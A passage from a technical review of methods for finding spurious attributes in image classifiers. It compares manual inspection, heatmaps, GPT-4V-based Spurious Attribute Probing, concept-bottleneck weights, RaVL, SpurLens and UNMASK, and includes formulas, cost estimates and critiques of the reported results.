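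Tian and colleagues object that manual inspection lets in chance associations, which is a fair criticism of their own procedure. If "fence" is in the list for "freight truck", the right answer to "Is this part of the truck?" is no, whether or not the classifier uses fences. Five workers, a researcher or a computer program would all give that answer. Excluding chance associations requires a separate test of whether the classifier relies on the attribute.

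Salient ImageNet shows workers only the neurons that add a lot to the network's score for the category, so they should never see a feature that the network ignores, such as a fence. But classifiers differ in how much they rely on a given feature. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, adding noise to a background feature of police vans lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 44.6 points and a CLIP model's by only 3.1, so anyone who uses the list of features to correct CLIP would need to check them again on CLIP.

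The wording of the question can also cause errors. In early trials, Singla and Feizi defined a spurious attribute as one that could be removed without changing the object's label. Workers then called a dog's limbs spurious, because a dog is still recognisable without them. Their answer fit the definition, which tests whether an attribute is necessary rather than whether it is separate from the object. Asking instead whether the attribute was part of the object made limbs a core attribute.

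### Whether heatmaps reveal unsuspected cues

A heatmap could in principle show whether the classifier relies on the fence, which would stay dark if the classifier were not using it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested how far people can trust such evidence. They added an artificial cue (a small text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one category, so that they knew what the resulting classifier relied on. When they added the cue to images that the classifier had placed in other categories, it switched to the cue's category more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for normal classifiers.

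In the human part of the study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible spurious cues and gave the other no warning. Participants saw one of three kinds of explanation or only the classifier's predictions. The median ratings were:

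| Explanation | Normal classifier, no warning | Cue-reliant classifier, no warning | Normal classifier, warning | Cue-reliant classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, no group clearly rejected the cue-reliant classifier. People who saw heatmaps rated it 3, the middle of the scale and one point lower than the normal classifier, and a warning did not lower that rating further. Only people who had both a warning and concept scores gave it a median rating below 3. Concept scores measure how much the classifier's score for a category depends on something the user has chosen to test, so they help only if the user already suspects the cue.

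Heatmaps can also suggest that a classifier relies on a cue when it does not. Adebayo and colleagues compared heatmaps with an ideal one that highlighted only the cue, using a similarity measure on which 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. With the tag in the dog pictures, four heatmap methods scored 0.71 to 0.88 for the classifier that relied on the tag and 0.73 to 0.81 for the one that did not. In hand X-rays, the two ranges did not overlap, at 0.65 to 0.81 for the classifier that relied on the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for the other.

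A judge who sees a heatmap highlight a fence cannot be sure that the classifier uses the fence. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no distinct shape to highlight. Singla and Feizi acknowledge that their procedure may similarly miss cues that do not occupy a particular region of the image.

These results apply only partly to Salient ImageNet. Adebayo and colleagues tested classifiers without adversarial training and used heatmaps for whole predictions, while Salient ImageNet's heatmaps show where a single neuron responds. Salient ImageNet's workers also didn't have to suspect a cue in advance, because the procedure selected the images that activated the neuron most. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more optimistic view of explanations in general and argues that some may be effective even for unknown cues. However, it evaluates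 the explanation methods themselves, and an explanation can contain the right information without people noticing it.

People can also disagree about what a set of images has in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) studied how people interpret the output of slice discovery algorithms, which group together images that a classifier seems to do badly on. Different users formed different hypotheses about the same group. Even when a description fitted most images in a group, the classifier did not necessarily do badly on all images that matched it. For example, a person might correctly notice that most misclassified trucks are on gravel but wrongly conclude that gravel causes the errors.

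### What manual inspection costs

The published pay rates suggest that manual identification is affordable for ImageNet, although Tian and colleagues call the method "prohibitively expensive". The totals below are the number of judgements multiplied by the pay for each, excluding marketplace fees and the separate heatmap checks.

| Study | Items | Judgements | Pay per judgement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
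| Salient ImageNet, first round | 1,160 neurons | 5,800 | $0.10 | $580 |
| Salient ImageNet, extension | 3,840 neurons | 19,200 | $0.10 | $1,920 |
| Wong and colleagues | 2,000 category pairs | 10,000 | $0.07 | $700 |

The first row assumes five judgements per neuron, as the procedure specifies. But the paper's figures of 205 workers and an average of 5.66 tasks each imply only about 1,160 judgements. For the extension, the reported number of tasks matches five judgements per neuron.

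Covering all of ImageNet thus cost about $2,500 in pay. Workers earned about $8 an hour, so this comes to some 310 hours, or 45 seconds per judgement. Neuhaus and colleagues needed about 13 hours for their first pass because one person judged ten components at a time.

Inspecting an attribute pool need not cost more. ArGue keeps three attributes per category, or 3,000 for ImageNet. At Salient ImageNet's rate, five workers could judge them all for $1,500. Judging all 15 attributes that the language model first proposes for each category would cost $7,500.

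Labels made for one classifier can also be used with others. Neuhaus and colleagues use theirs in SpuFix, a method that subtracts whatever a spurious component adds to a category's score. On the adversarially trained network, SpuFix raised the Spurious ImageNet result from 0.630 to 0.763, while ordinary accuracy fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. It can find matching directions in other networks without new human labels, although the benefit is often small. For one large CLIP model, the result rose only from 0.912 to 0.914.

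Cost is a stronger objection when the categories change often or require expert knowledge. Each new set of categories needs new judgements, and online workers may not know which markings belong to a particular aircraft or flower. For medical images, the judge may have to be a radiologist, whose time costs far more than $8 an hour.

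## Finding spurious attributes by querying a multimodal language model

A language model asked to describe a truck may mention "road", which is a spurious attribute. Tian and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding instructions to ArGue's usual question, such as to focus only on the object or to describe nothing else. Across six versions of the prompt, the share of spurious attributes fell only from 6.06% to 5.76%.

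Spurious Attribute Probing (SAP), an automatic method, asks a multimodal language model to list an object's surroundings and then to identify which of the listed things belong to the object. A small classifier then estimates how much each attribute matters, and a threshold determines which non-core attributes count as spurious.

### Three questions about the training images

The language model is GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. For each category, SAP gives it training images and three questions:

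1. What visual cues are in the photo?
2. Are the listed objects part of the category's object, such as the truck?
3. What does that object look like in detail?

The first two answers together give the non-core attributes. For a truck, GPT-4V might list a cab, a road and some trees, and then label the road and the trees as not part of the truck. The third answer gives the core attributes, such as "large wheels". SAP phrases each question in several ways to get fuller answers.

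The second question is close to the one Singla and Feizi asked their workers, but GPT-4V replaces the workers. GPT-4V's mistakes carry over into the later steps. If it labels the trailer as a separate object, SAP may list the trailer as spurious. If its detailed description includes the gravel under the truck, "gravel" can end up among the core attributes, which no later step checks.

Even a correct core attribute can mislead a classifier. In a case study from *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026), CLIP confused a yellow aubergine with other yellow things, such as lemons. CLIP's accuracy fell from 81.02% on ordinary pictures to 51.25% on pictures with changed colours. SAP would not flag such a cue, because an object's colour is part of the object.

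Tian and colleagues also found that GPT-4V's answers to the same input ranged from a single word to a paragraph, and some were refusals. Their program keeps only bulleted answers of suitable length and removes duplicates. When two attributes are nearly the same, such as "ice surface" and "glacier", it typically keeps one at random. Two runs on the same images can therefore produce different lists.

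### A linear classifier over attribute scores

To estimate how much each attribute matters, SAP trains a concept bottleneck model. Such a model first scores an image on a set of named concepts and then predicts the category from those scores alone. Here the concepts are the attributes of all the categories, $a_1, \dots, a_N$. The score of image $x$ on attribute $a_j$ is the dot product of their CLIP vectors, which equals cosine similarity if both vectors have length one:

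$$g_j(x) = \phi_I(x) \cdot \phi_L(a_j)$$

A table of weights $W$ turns these scores into a probability for each category $i$:

$$P(i \mid x) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_j W_{ij}\, g_j(x)\right)}{\sum_c \exp\left(\sum_j W_{cj}\, g_j(x)\right)}$$

Training adjusts only the weights $W$, leaving CLIP unchanged, to give the labelled images high probabilities for their correct categories. A large $W_{ij}$ means that similarity to attribute $j$ strongly raises the score for category $i$.

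The design follows *Language in a Bottle*, in which Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022) built such classifiers from attributes written by GPT-3. They considered a handful of images per category too few to learn the weights from scratch, so they started each weight higher if GPT-3 had proposed that attribute for that category. They also rescaled each attribute's weights to add up to one across all categories.

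The rescaling matters for SAP because SAP compares the weights of different attributes. Adding the same amount to every category's weight for "road" doesn't change any predictions, but can move "road" above "wheels" in the ranking for trucks. The formula Tian and colleagues give for SAP has no rescaling step, although they report their weights as percentages.

### The threshold

SAP calls a non-core attribute spurious if its weight is at least that of the category's weakest core attribute. With $A_i^+$ for the core attributes of category $i$ and $\tilde{A}_i^-$ for its non-core attributes, the threshold $\gamma_i$ and the list of spurious attributes $A_i^-$ are

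$$\gamma_i = \min_{a_j \in A_i^+} W_{ij}, \qquad A_i^- = \{\, a_j \in \tilde{A}_i^- : W_{ij} \ge \gamma_i \,\}$$

Tian and colleagues set a separate threshold for each category because the weights are distributed very differently from one category to the next.

Suppose "freight truck" has these six attributes, with invented weights and similarities:

| Attribute | Type | Weight | Similarity, truck on a road | Similarity, truck drawn on blank paper |
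|---|---|---|---|---|
| cargo trailer | core | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| cab | core | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| wheels | core | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| road | non-core | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| trees | non-core | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| fence | non-core | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Multiplying each weight by its similarity and summing gives a truck score of 0.69 for the photograph and 0.59 for the drawing. The missing road accounts for about four-fifths of the drop. The threshold is 0.30, set by the weakest core attribute, "wheels". "Road" and "trees" reach this threshold and count as spurious, while SAP discards "fence" as a probable coincidence.

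If GPT-4V also mentions mudflaps, and "mudflaps" gets a weight of 0.05, the threshold drops to 0.05 and "fence" becomes spurious, although its own weight has not changed. If GPT-4V had instead failed to mention the wheels, the threshold would be 0.55 and "trees" would no longer count as spurious. Whether any non-core attribute counts as spurious therefore depends on the least important core attribute that GPT-4V happens to name.

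A longer description of the object therefore tends to weaken the filter. If the weights were pure noise, core and non-core attributes would be equally likely to appear at any rank, and a given non-core attribute would rank below all $k$ core attributes with probability $1/(k+1)$. SAP would then label it spurious 75% of the time with three core attributes and 91% with ten.

Attributes with similar meanings cause another problem, because they can share a weight in any proportion. If "road", "street" and "asphalt" always had the same score, only the sum of their weights would affect the predictions. If a total of 0.80 went entirely to "road", that word would pass the threshold of 0.30, but if the total were split evenly, each word would get 0.27 and SAP would discard all three. "Wheels" and "tyres" could share a weight in the same way, which would lower the threshold.

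CLIP's scores for related words are not identical, so some splits fit the training images better than others, but 16 images per category are weak evidence for choosing between them. Removing near-duplicates helps only with the most obvious cases. In *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names*, the scores for 634 attributes were visibly more correlated with each other than the individual numbers in CLIP's image vectors were.

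On a large dataset, the weights are not unique even without synonyms. With four attributes per category, ImageNet would have 4,000 attribute scores, all calculated from the 512 numbers in a ViT-B/16 image vector, so infinitely many weight tables would give exactly the same predictions. Which one training reaches depends partly on the starting values.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) showed in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that the words may matter little in such a model. Linear bottlenecks reached more than 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet categories when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law. Some of the models they criticise learn the concept scores, whereas SAP takes them directly from CLIP, but both kinds reduce to an ordinary linear classifier on the image vector. Good accuracy is therefore no evidence that the weights reflect what the attributes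 mean.

### What a high weight measures

The weight for "road" is informative only if CLIP's "road" score depends on whether the picture contains a road. Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this for parts of objects, using three groups of pictures. On ImageNet, the average scores were:

| Pictures | Average CLIP score for the part |
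|---|---|
| Category that normally has the part, part visible | 19.35 |
| Same category, part not visible | 19.18 |
| Another category, which lacks the part | 14.82 |

Within a category, pictures without the part scored higher than pictures with it in 40% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The score mostly reflected the kind of object in the picture. The test did not cover surroundings, but if CLIP treats them similarly, a truck on blank paper could still get a high "road" score. The drop from 0.26 to 0.16 in the invented example would then be too large.

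Researchers call this problem leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) defines it as a concept score carrying information about the label that does not fit the concept's name, and notes that it is hard to detect because it does not reduce accuracy. *CHOQOLATE* (2026) describes CLIP's concept scores as entangled with those of correlated concepts. A high weight for "road" may therefore partly reflect the truck's appearance.

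The weights also come from a different classifier than the one SAP is meant to improve. CPL and ArGue compare an image with category texts, while the bottleneck is a new linear classifier trained on attribute scores. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) argues that training this new classifier changes the decision rule, so its weights do not explain the original model.

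The difference may lead SAP to overstate the problem. *From What to How* (2025) compared CLIP used with category texts to linear classifiers trained on CLIP's image vectors. CLIP with category texts was more robust in the tests, which included 50 of the spurious features found by Neuhaus and colleagues.

In few-shot use, the bottleneck learns from the same few images that GPT-4V describes, so the filter can discard only coincidences that the linear classifier has not learned.

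### How much the filter adds

Tian and colleagues tested the threshold with a training method called Spurious Attribute Shielding (SAS), which uses SAP's lists. For each spurious attribute of a category, SAS generates 16 pictures with Stable Diffusion, an image generator. It treats "road", for example, as an extra category and trains the model to distinguish trucks from roads. The total loss, which training tries to minimise, is

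$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{ce} + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{pse}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{ce}$ is the usual penalty for giving the correct category a low probability. $\mathcal{L}_{pse}$ is the same kind of penalty when the only options are a category and its spurious attributes. $\lambda$ sets the weight of this extra task, and a value of about 2 gave the best balance.

The researchers replaced SAP's adaptive threshold with fixed ones and ran the base-to-new test. The accuracies are averages over 11 datasets and 11 few-shot methods:

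| Threshold | Base categories | New categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 82.95% | 76.21% |
| 0.2 | 83.16% | 76.60% |
| 0.4 | 83.53% | 76.41% |
| 0.6 | 83.43% | 76.01% |
| 0.8 | 83.28% | 75.30% |
| 1.0 | 83.23% | 74.82% |
| Adaptive | 83.64% | 77.36% |

If no weight is negative, a threshold of 0.0 lets every non-core attribute through. At 1.0, the figures are identical to those for training without SAS ($\lambda = 0$), so apparently no attribute passes. Using every attribute that GPT-4V labels non-core therefore raises accuracy on new categories by 1.39 points, a little over half of the total improvement, and the adaptive filter adds the other 1.15.

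However, the starting figure of 74.82% does not match the paper's detailed results. Averaging those over the same number of methods and datasets gives 75.47% without SAS, which is 0.65 points higher, and 77.34% with SAS, which agrees with the table above. Measured from 75.47%, the unfiltered lists add only 0.74 points, and the filter accounts for about 61% of the total gain. The filter adds 1.15 points with either starting figure, because that is the difference between two runs that both use SAS.

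The filter's benefit depends on how the threshold is set. The best fixed threshold is only 0.39 points better than no filter, and thresholds of 0.6 and above are worse than no filter. This supports setting a separate threshold for each category, despite the drawbacks of using the weakest core attribute.

The 1.15 points do not isolate the harm done by chance associations, because a stricter filter also leaves fewer extra categories to train on, and some of the discarded attributes may have low weights only because a similar attribute received the weight instead. The result also comes from training with SAS, and deleting words from an attribute pool may have a different effect.

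The content of the generated pictures seems to matter. For three of the methods, SAS averaged 76.36% on new categories when the pictures showed spurious attributes, and 73.53% when the same number of pictures showed the categories themselves.

### Examples of SAP's lists

Tian and colleagues published SAP's lists for four categories, along with the average weight of the spurious attributes and of all the attributes generated for the category:

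| Category | Average weight, all | Average weight, spurious | Spurious attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freight truck | 54.69% | 82.16% | road, street, trees, traffic light |
| Personal laptop | 46.73% | 77.34% | charger, mouse, worktable, coffee |
| Mountain bike | 43.02% | 74.81% | mountain, trees, swamp, road |
| Apple pie | 37.44% | 67.29% | plates, fork, tablecloth, dining car |

The spurious attributes have 1.5 to 1.8 times the average weight. The researchers take this as evidence that the classifier is biased towards them, but SAP selected these attributes partly because their weights were high. The percentages also aren't shares of a category's total, since four attributes averaging 82% add up to 328%.

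Most of the entries are plausible, and none is part of the object. "Road" and "street" both appear for the truck, so removing near-duplicates did not merge them, and both had enough weight to be kept. "Dining car" is an odd attribute for an apple pie, as is "swamp" for a mountain bike. They may come from one or two unusual training photographs, or GPT-4V may have misread a picture.

Tian and colleagues report that 62.48% of ImageNet's images contain at least one of SAP's attributes. Across datasets, the share ranges from 42.68% for DTD, a dataset of textures, to 73.54% for a dataset of pets.

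Another test used a version of ColoredMNIST in which the spurious cue is known in advance. Each digit has its own background colour in the training set, while the test set assigns colours at random. GPT-4V correctly identified the cue with phrases such as "green background". Training with SAS then raised the accuracy of CoCoOp from 72.47% to 84.70%, with similar gains for two other methods. This is good evidence that the procedure can find a strong and obvious cue, though a plain coloured background is much easier to name than the surroundings of a truck.

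### How many images, and which language model

SAP needs images because an object's surroundings differ between datasets. One dataset may show vehicles on motorways and another in car parks, while the wheels and doors stay the same. If only a category's name is available, SAP has no images to inspect, but a person or a text-only language model could still guess what usually surrounds the object.

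To find out how many images are enough, Tian and colleagues expanded the training set to 256 images per category and showed GPT-4V between 1 and 64 of them. They tested CoCoOp and two other few-shot methods, MaPLe and PromptSRC. Accuracy on new categories was:

| Images shown to GPT-4V | CoCoOp | MaPLe | PromptSRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.62% | 81.98% | 82.59% |
| 4 | 76.84% | 83.47% | 84.13% |
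| 16 | 78.10% | 84.49% | 85.46% |
| 64 | 78.28% | 84.53% | 85.68% |

Going from 1 image to 16 added about 2.5 to 2.9 points, and going from 16 to 64 added at most 0.22. This fits what one would expect from sampling. A cue in 15% of a category's photographs has a 93% chance of appearing in at least one of 16 random images. A cue in only 5% has a 44% chance of being missed, but missing it may hardly affect average accuracy.

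The choice of language model makes a larger difference. The next table gives accuracy on new categories with the usual 16 training images. The first row is the average of the paper's detailed results for training without SAS.

| Language model used for SAP | CoCoOp | MaPLe | PromptSRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.69% | 75.14% | 76.10% |
| BLIP-2 | 72.28% | 76.20% | 76.43% |
| LLaVA | 72.79% | 76.83% | 77.01% |
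| InternVL | 73.14% | 77.25% | 77.37% |
| GPT-4V | 73.50% | 77.69% | 77.88% |

With BLIP-2, the weakest of the four, SAS gains between a fifth and two-fifths as much as it does with GPT-4V. Tian and colleagues attribute this to BLIP-2's limited vocabulary, which makes its core and spurious attributes too broad. Elsewhere they give lower starting figures for CoCoOp (70.05%) and PromptSRC (73.78%). Using those figures would make the gains look larger and the choice of language model less important, but the higher starting figure for CoCoOp, 71.69%, matches the result its developers published.

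### Time and cost

Querying GPT-4V took 90 minutes for ImageNet and between 3 and 35 minutes for each of the other ten datasets, a little over three and a half hours in total, not counting filtering the answers. The manual inspections of ImageNet took people between about 13 and about 310 hours.

The saving in money is smaller. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the preview version of GPT-4V cost $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, where a token is a small unit of text or image. If SAP requires three questions about each of ImageNet's 16,000 few-shot images, and each question uses 1,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens, the total would be about $620. Asking each question in several ways would multiply that. Five workers could judge ArGue's 3,000 ImageNet attributes for about $1,500.

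OpenAI shut down the preview version of GPT-4V on December 6, 2024, and scheduled its successor, GPT-4 Turbo, for shutdown on October 23, 2026. The newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are due to be shut down in January 2027, and OpenAI recommends a GPT-6 model in their place. Anyone who repeats the experiment will therefore probably have to use a different language model, which will change the lists. A stronger model should make fewer mistakes about which things belong to the object, but the problems with the weights would remain, because they come from CLIP's scores and the linear classifier.

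## Other automatic methods, and how far they agree with human judgement

SAP gets its candidates from the training images and confirms them with the weights of a separate classifier. Other automatic methods look for candidates in a language model's general knowledge, in captions of misclassified images, or in pieces of the images themselves. They also require very different amounts of evidence to label a candidate spurious.

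### Candidates from general knowledge, captions and image regions

RoboShot, introduced in *Zero-Shot Robustification of Zero-Shot Models* (2023), requires the least. It gives a language model only a description of the task and asks which concepts are likely to be harmful or helpful. It turns each answer into a vector $v$ and subtracts the harmful ones from the image's vector $x$:

$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot v}{v \cdot v}\, v$$

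The result is at right angles to $v$, so if $v$ stands for "road", the road no longer affects the classification. RoboShot then strengthens the helpful components. It needs no labels or training, so it works even on a dataset that nobody has inspected.

However, this procedure doesn't check whether roads are common in the pictures or whether the classifier relies on them. The paper also acknowledges that a harmful vector partly overlaps with other concepts. For example, if an image vector has 4 units of "truck" and 2 of "road", and the supposed road vector is 0.28 truck and 0.96 road, the subtraction leaves about 3.1 units of truck and −0.9 of road, so it removes some of the evidence for the truck as well.

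Bias-to-Text, from *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023), uses a captioning model to describe the images a classifier gets wrong. A keyword program then extracts up to 20 phrases of at most three words from the captions, and CLIP scores each phrase by how much better it matches the misclassified images than the correctly classified ones. If a classifier often mistakes boats on trailers for trucks, "road" may rank near the top.

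A phrase with a high score accompanies errors but does not necessarily cause them, as in the earlier example of misclassified trucks on gravel. Captions also rarely mention what is missing from a picture. If the classifier fails on pictures of trucks without roads, their captions will not contain "road", and the top keyword may be "white background" or "drawing".

Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *RAVL*, use image regions instead of words at this stage. To examine a fine-tuned vision-language model, their method, RaVL, cuts labelled test images into regions, computes a vector for each and groups similar regions into clusters. One cluster might contain flowers and another butterfly wings.

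RaVL then looks at misclassified images from categories that the model recognises less well when the cluster is present. The cluster's influence score is the share of these images in which the region that best matches the wrong answer belongs to the cluster. RaVL discards clusters that score below 0.25 and ranks the rest by a performance gap. For one category, the gap is

$$G = w\,(p_{\text{in}} - p_{\text{out}}), \qquad w = \frac{2\min(n_{\text{in}}, n_{\text{out}})}{n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}}$$

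where $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$ are the accuracies on images with and without the cluster, and $n_{\text{in}}$ and $n_{\text{out}}$ are the numbers of such images. The final ranking adds up the absolute values over all categories. If flowers appear in 40 of 100 bird pictures, and accuracy is 60% with flowers and 90% without, the gap is −0.24. If they appear in only five of the 100, the same difference in accuracy gives −0.03. A coincidence in a few pictures therefore has little effect on the ranking, although the formula is not a test of statistical significance.

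To test RaVL, the researchers planted correlations in the training data of 654 models, so that they knew which cue each model had learned. On average, 61.8% of RaVL's ten highest-ranked results matched the planted cue, compared with 21.2% for random choice. In the 168 cases where the model had learned the cue most strongly, the figure was 91.1% for RaVL and 42.0% for the best rival method. This is better evidence than a list that looks plausible. But every model had learned a planted cue, so the test does not show how many false alarms RaVL would raise on a model without one. RaVL also returns clusters of image regions, which someone has to name before deleting the matching words from an attribute pool.

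### SpurLens

Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2025), in *SpurLens*, combine a language model's suggestions with measurements on real images. They study multimodal language models, which answer questions such as "Is there a fire hydrant in the image?". For each kind of object, SpurLens works in five steps:

1. GPT-4 lists 32 objects or background elements that commonly appear in pictures of the object.
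2. GPT-4 answers further questions about each candidate, and SpurLens drops those that are part of the object, hard to see, easy to confuse with the object or almost always found with it.
3. OWLv2, a detector that can search for any object named in words, scores every image for each remaining cue.
4. The model under test answers three yes-or-no questions about the $K$ images with the highest scores for a cue and the $K$ with the lowest. All of them contain the object.
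5. SpurLens subtracts the accuracy on the low-scoring images from the accuracy on the high-scoring ones, and selects the cue with the largest gap.

Llama-3.2, for example, recognised fire hydrants 96% of the time in street scenes but 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse.

The researchers used three datasets: HardImageNet, which covers 15 ImageNet categories with strong spurious cues; the 100 ImageNet categories that Neuhaus and colleagues studied closely; and 79 categories from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. $K$ was 50 for the first two and 100 for COCO. The largest average gap was on COCO, where GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 88.0% with the selected cue to 67.6% without it.

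Part of each gap comes from the selection itself. Among many candidates, one will show a large gap by chance even if none has any effect. The researchers estimated this by ranking the images at random 16 times and keeping the largest gap. For HardImageNet, they also used an existing ranking that relies on Salient ImageNet's human-labelled features. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Dataset and ranking | Qwen2-VL | Llama-3.2 | LLaVA-v1.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
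|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardImageNet, SpurLens | 5.9 | 15.0 | 13.2 | 12.6 |
| HardImageNet, human-labelled features | 5.8 | 12.1 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| HardImageNet, random | 5.3 | 8.5 | 7.4 | 9.1 |
| COCO, SpurLens | 15.2 | 14.8 | 16.0 | 20.4 |
| COCO, random | 8.7 | 8.6 | 8.4 | 10.6 |
| 100 ImageNet categories, SpurLens | 6.7 | 17.7 | 15.7 | 11.9 |
| 100 ImageNet categories, random | 5.0 | 9.4 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

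Random rankings produce gaps between half and nine-tenths as large as SpurLens's. The difference is probably real in most cases, but it is only 0.6 points for Qwen2-VL on HardImageNet. If more than 16 of the 32 candidates usually pass the filters, the random figures are also too low for a fair comparison. Choosing the cue on half of the images and measuring its gap on the other half would remove the selection bias.

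Hosseini and colleagues conclude that SpurLens is more effective than past work, but the table does not support a comparison with the human-labelled features. SpurLens can pick the best of many rankings for each model, while the human-labelled ranking is fixed in advance. For GPT-4o-mini, even the best of 16 random rankings has a larger gap than the human-labelled one.

A real gap can also be caused by something other than the named feature. GPT-4o-mini's recognition rate for keyboards was 67.2 percentage points lower in images without a wrist rest. Images with a wrist rest are probably close-ups of desks, while many of the others may show a small keyboard in the corner of a room. If so, the gap is mostly due to the size of the keyboard in the image.

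Some of the cues SpurLens selected are not separate from the object. It selected "turbine" for airplanes and, for one model, "mirror" for motorcycles. For carrots, it selected "vegetable" for all five models tested on COCO, with gaps of 25 to 34 points. The detector may well have given the carrots themselves a high score for "vegetable", in which case SpurLens compared clearly visible carrots with hidden ones.

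The filters can also remove true spurious cues. One checks whether nearly all examples of the object have the cue, and another uses "train" and "railroad" as an example of an inseparable pair. Railway tracks cannot become a candidate for "train", and water would probably be removed for "fireboat". This makes sense for SpurLens, which needs pictures without the cue, and the researchers say that they aim for precision rather than completeness. But a list for cleaning an attribute pool should include such cues.

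The researchers describe SpurLens as free of human supervision, but their account of the HardImageNet test mentions a manual review of the detector's results.

### Testing a cue on new data, then removing it

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) point out that SpurLens compares images that happen to contain a cue with images that don't, which measures correlation rather than the cue's causal effect. Their method, UNMASK, tests correlation and reliance separately. It applies to text classifiers, where removing a cue is easier than in images.

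The main experiment uses MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. A language model reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "the second sentence contains a negation word". It writes each pattern as a line of code that checks whether a text has it. The model made 625 proposals, of which 172 remained after a program removed duplicates and faulty code.

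UNMASK then divides 5,000 labelled examples into two sets. In the first, it tests whether each pattern occurs unusually often with one of the labels, correcting for the large number of tests. It measures the strength of each association with an odds ratio, which is the odds of the label when the pattern is present divided by the odds when it is absent. Patterns that pass must pass again in the second set. UNMASK then removes patterns that predict the label poorly, keeps one pattern from each group of patterns that tend to occur together, and selects the ten with the best overall scores.

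The remaining steps test whether a classifier uses these patterns. UNMASK first looks at examples where the pattern is present but the associated label is wrong, and checks whether the classifier chooses that label unusually often. GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct answer. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the answer is still the same. For $n$ original texts $x_j$ and their edited versions $x'_j$, the average effect on the label $y$ that goes with the pattern is

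$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left[P(y \mid x'_j) - P(y \mid x_j)\right]$$

UNMASK flags the classifier as relying on the pattern if this probability falls by more than three percentage points and the drop is statistically significant.

The classifier BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns, while RoBERTa, a similar but more thoroughly trained classifier, relied on six. The three patterns that only BERT used had almost no effect on RoBERTa. Both had learned from the same data, so a list of correlations in that data would not have revealed this difference.

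The pattern with the highest odds ratio, 10.01, combines a word such as "always" in the first sentence with one such as "never" in the second. Neither classifier passed the test for this pattern, and Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a classifier does not necessarily rely on a strong correlation. But they report an average drop of 7.4 points for the pattern, well over the threshold, so the drop must have failed the significance test. The pattern occurs in only about 1% of the contradictions, so there may have been too few examples to show a significant drop.

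They also tested UNMASK on film reviews, where it found ten patterns in each of two datasets, mostly words such as "stupid" and "excellent". Thirteen of the 20 were common enough for the editing test, which did not show BERT relying on any of them. BERT may still use such words. The edits had to preserve the reviewer's opinion, so other words in the review presumably still expressed it.

This procedure deals with chance associations better than SAP's weight threshold because a coincidence in one set of examples seldom recurs in another. Of the 40 background objects in the earlier example, about three appeared at least twice in five pictures of trucks. On average, only about 0.3 of these would appear at least twice again in five new pictures. SAP has no second set, so a coincidence in the 16 training images can receive a high weight and stay on the list.

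Removing a cue from the picture also avoids the problem of "road", "street" and "asphalt" sharing a weight, because erasing the road removes the evidence for all three. The result does not depend on which parts of the truck GPT-4V mentioned, and the test can use the actual classifier instead of a concept bottleneck.

However, UNMASK would miss some harmful cues in few-shot training. If a classifier learns from 16 pictures of trucks, and five of them happen to contain fences, it may learn to rely on fences. The correlation would not appear in new pictures, so UNMASK would discard "fence" before testing whether the classifier uses it. For a few-shot classifier, it would be safer to test reliance on every candidate and use the second set only to explain where the reliance came from.

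The method is also harder to apply to images than to text. A program can verify that a word is gone, but erasing a road from an image may leave blurred patches that themselves affect the classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that even in text, an edit cannot keep everything else the same. When several patterns occur in the same text, UNMASK usually removes them together, so the measured effect may overstate the importance of each.

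### How often people accept what a model proposes

The clearest figures on human acceptance come from SpuriVerse, a set of test questions about images. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected GPT-4o's wrong answers on four existing benchmarks and asked GPT-4o which errors resulted from a spurious cue. For example, an umbrella might lead a model to say that it is raining when the picture shows sunlight. People then reviewed every error GPT-4o had attributed to such a cue and corrected the description of the cue where necessary.

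| Stage | Number | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Questions put to GPT-4o | 55,911 | |
| Wrong answers | 11,225 | 20.1% |
| Errors that GPT-4o attributed to a spurious cue | 1,717 | 15.3% |
| Attributions that people accepted | 194 | 11.3% |
| Cues that passed a test with generated images | 124 | 63.9% |

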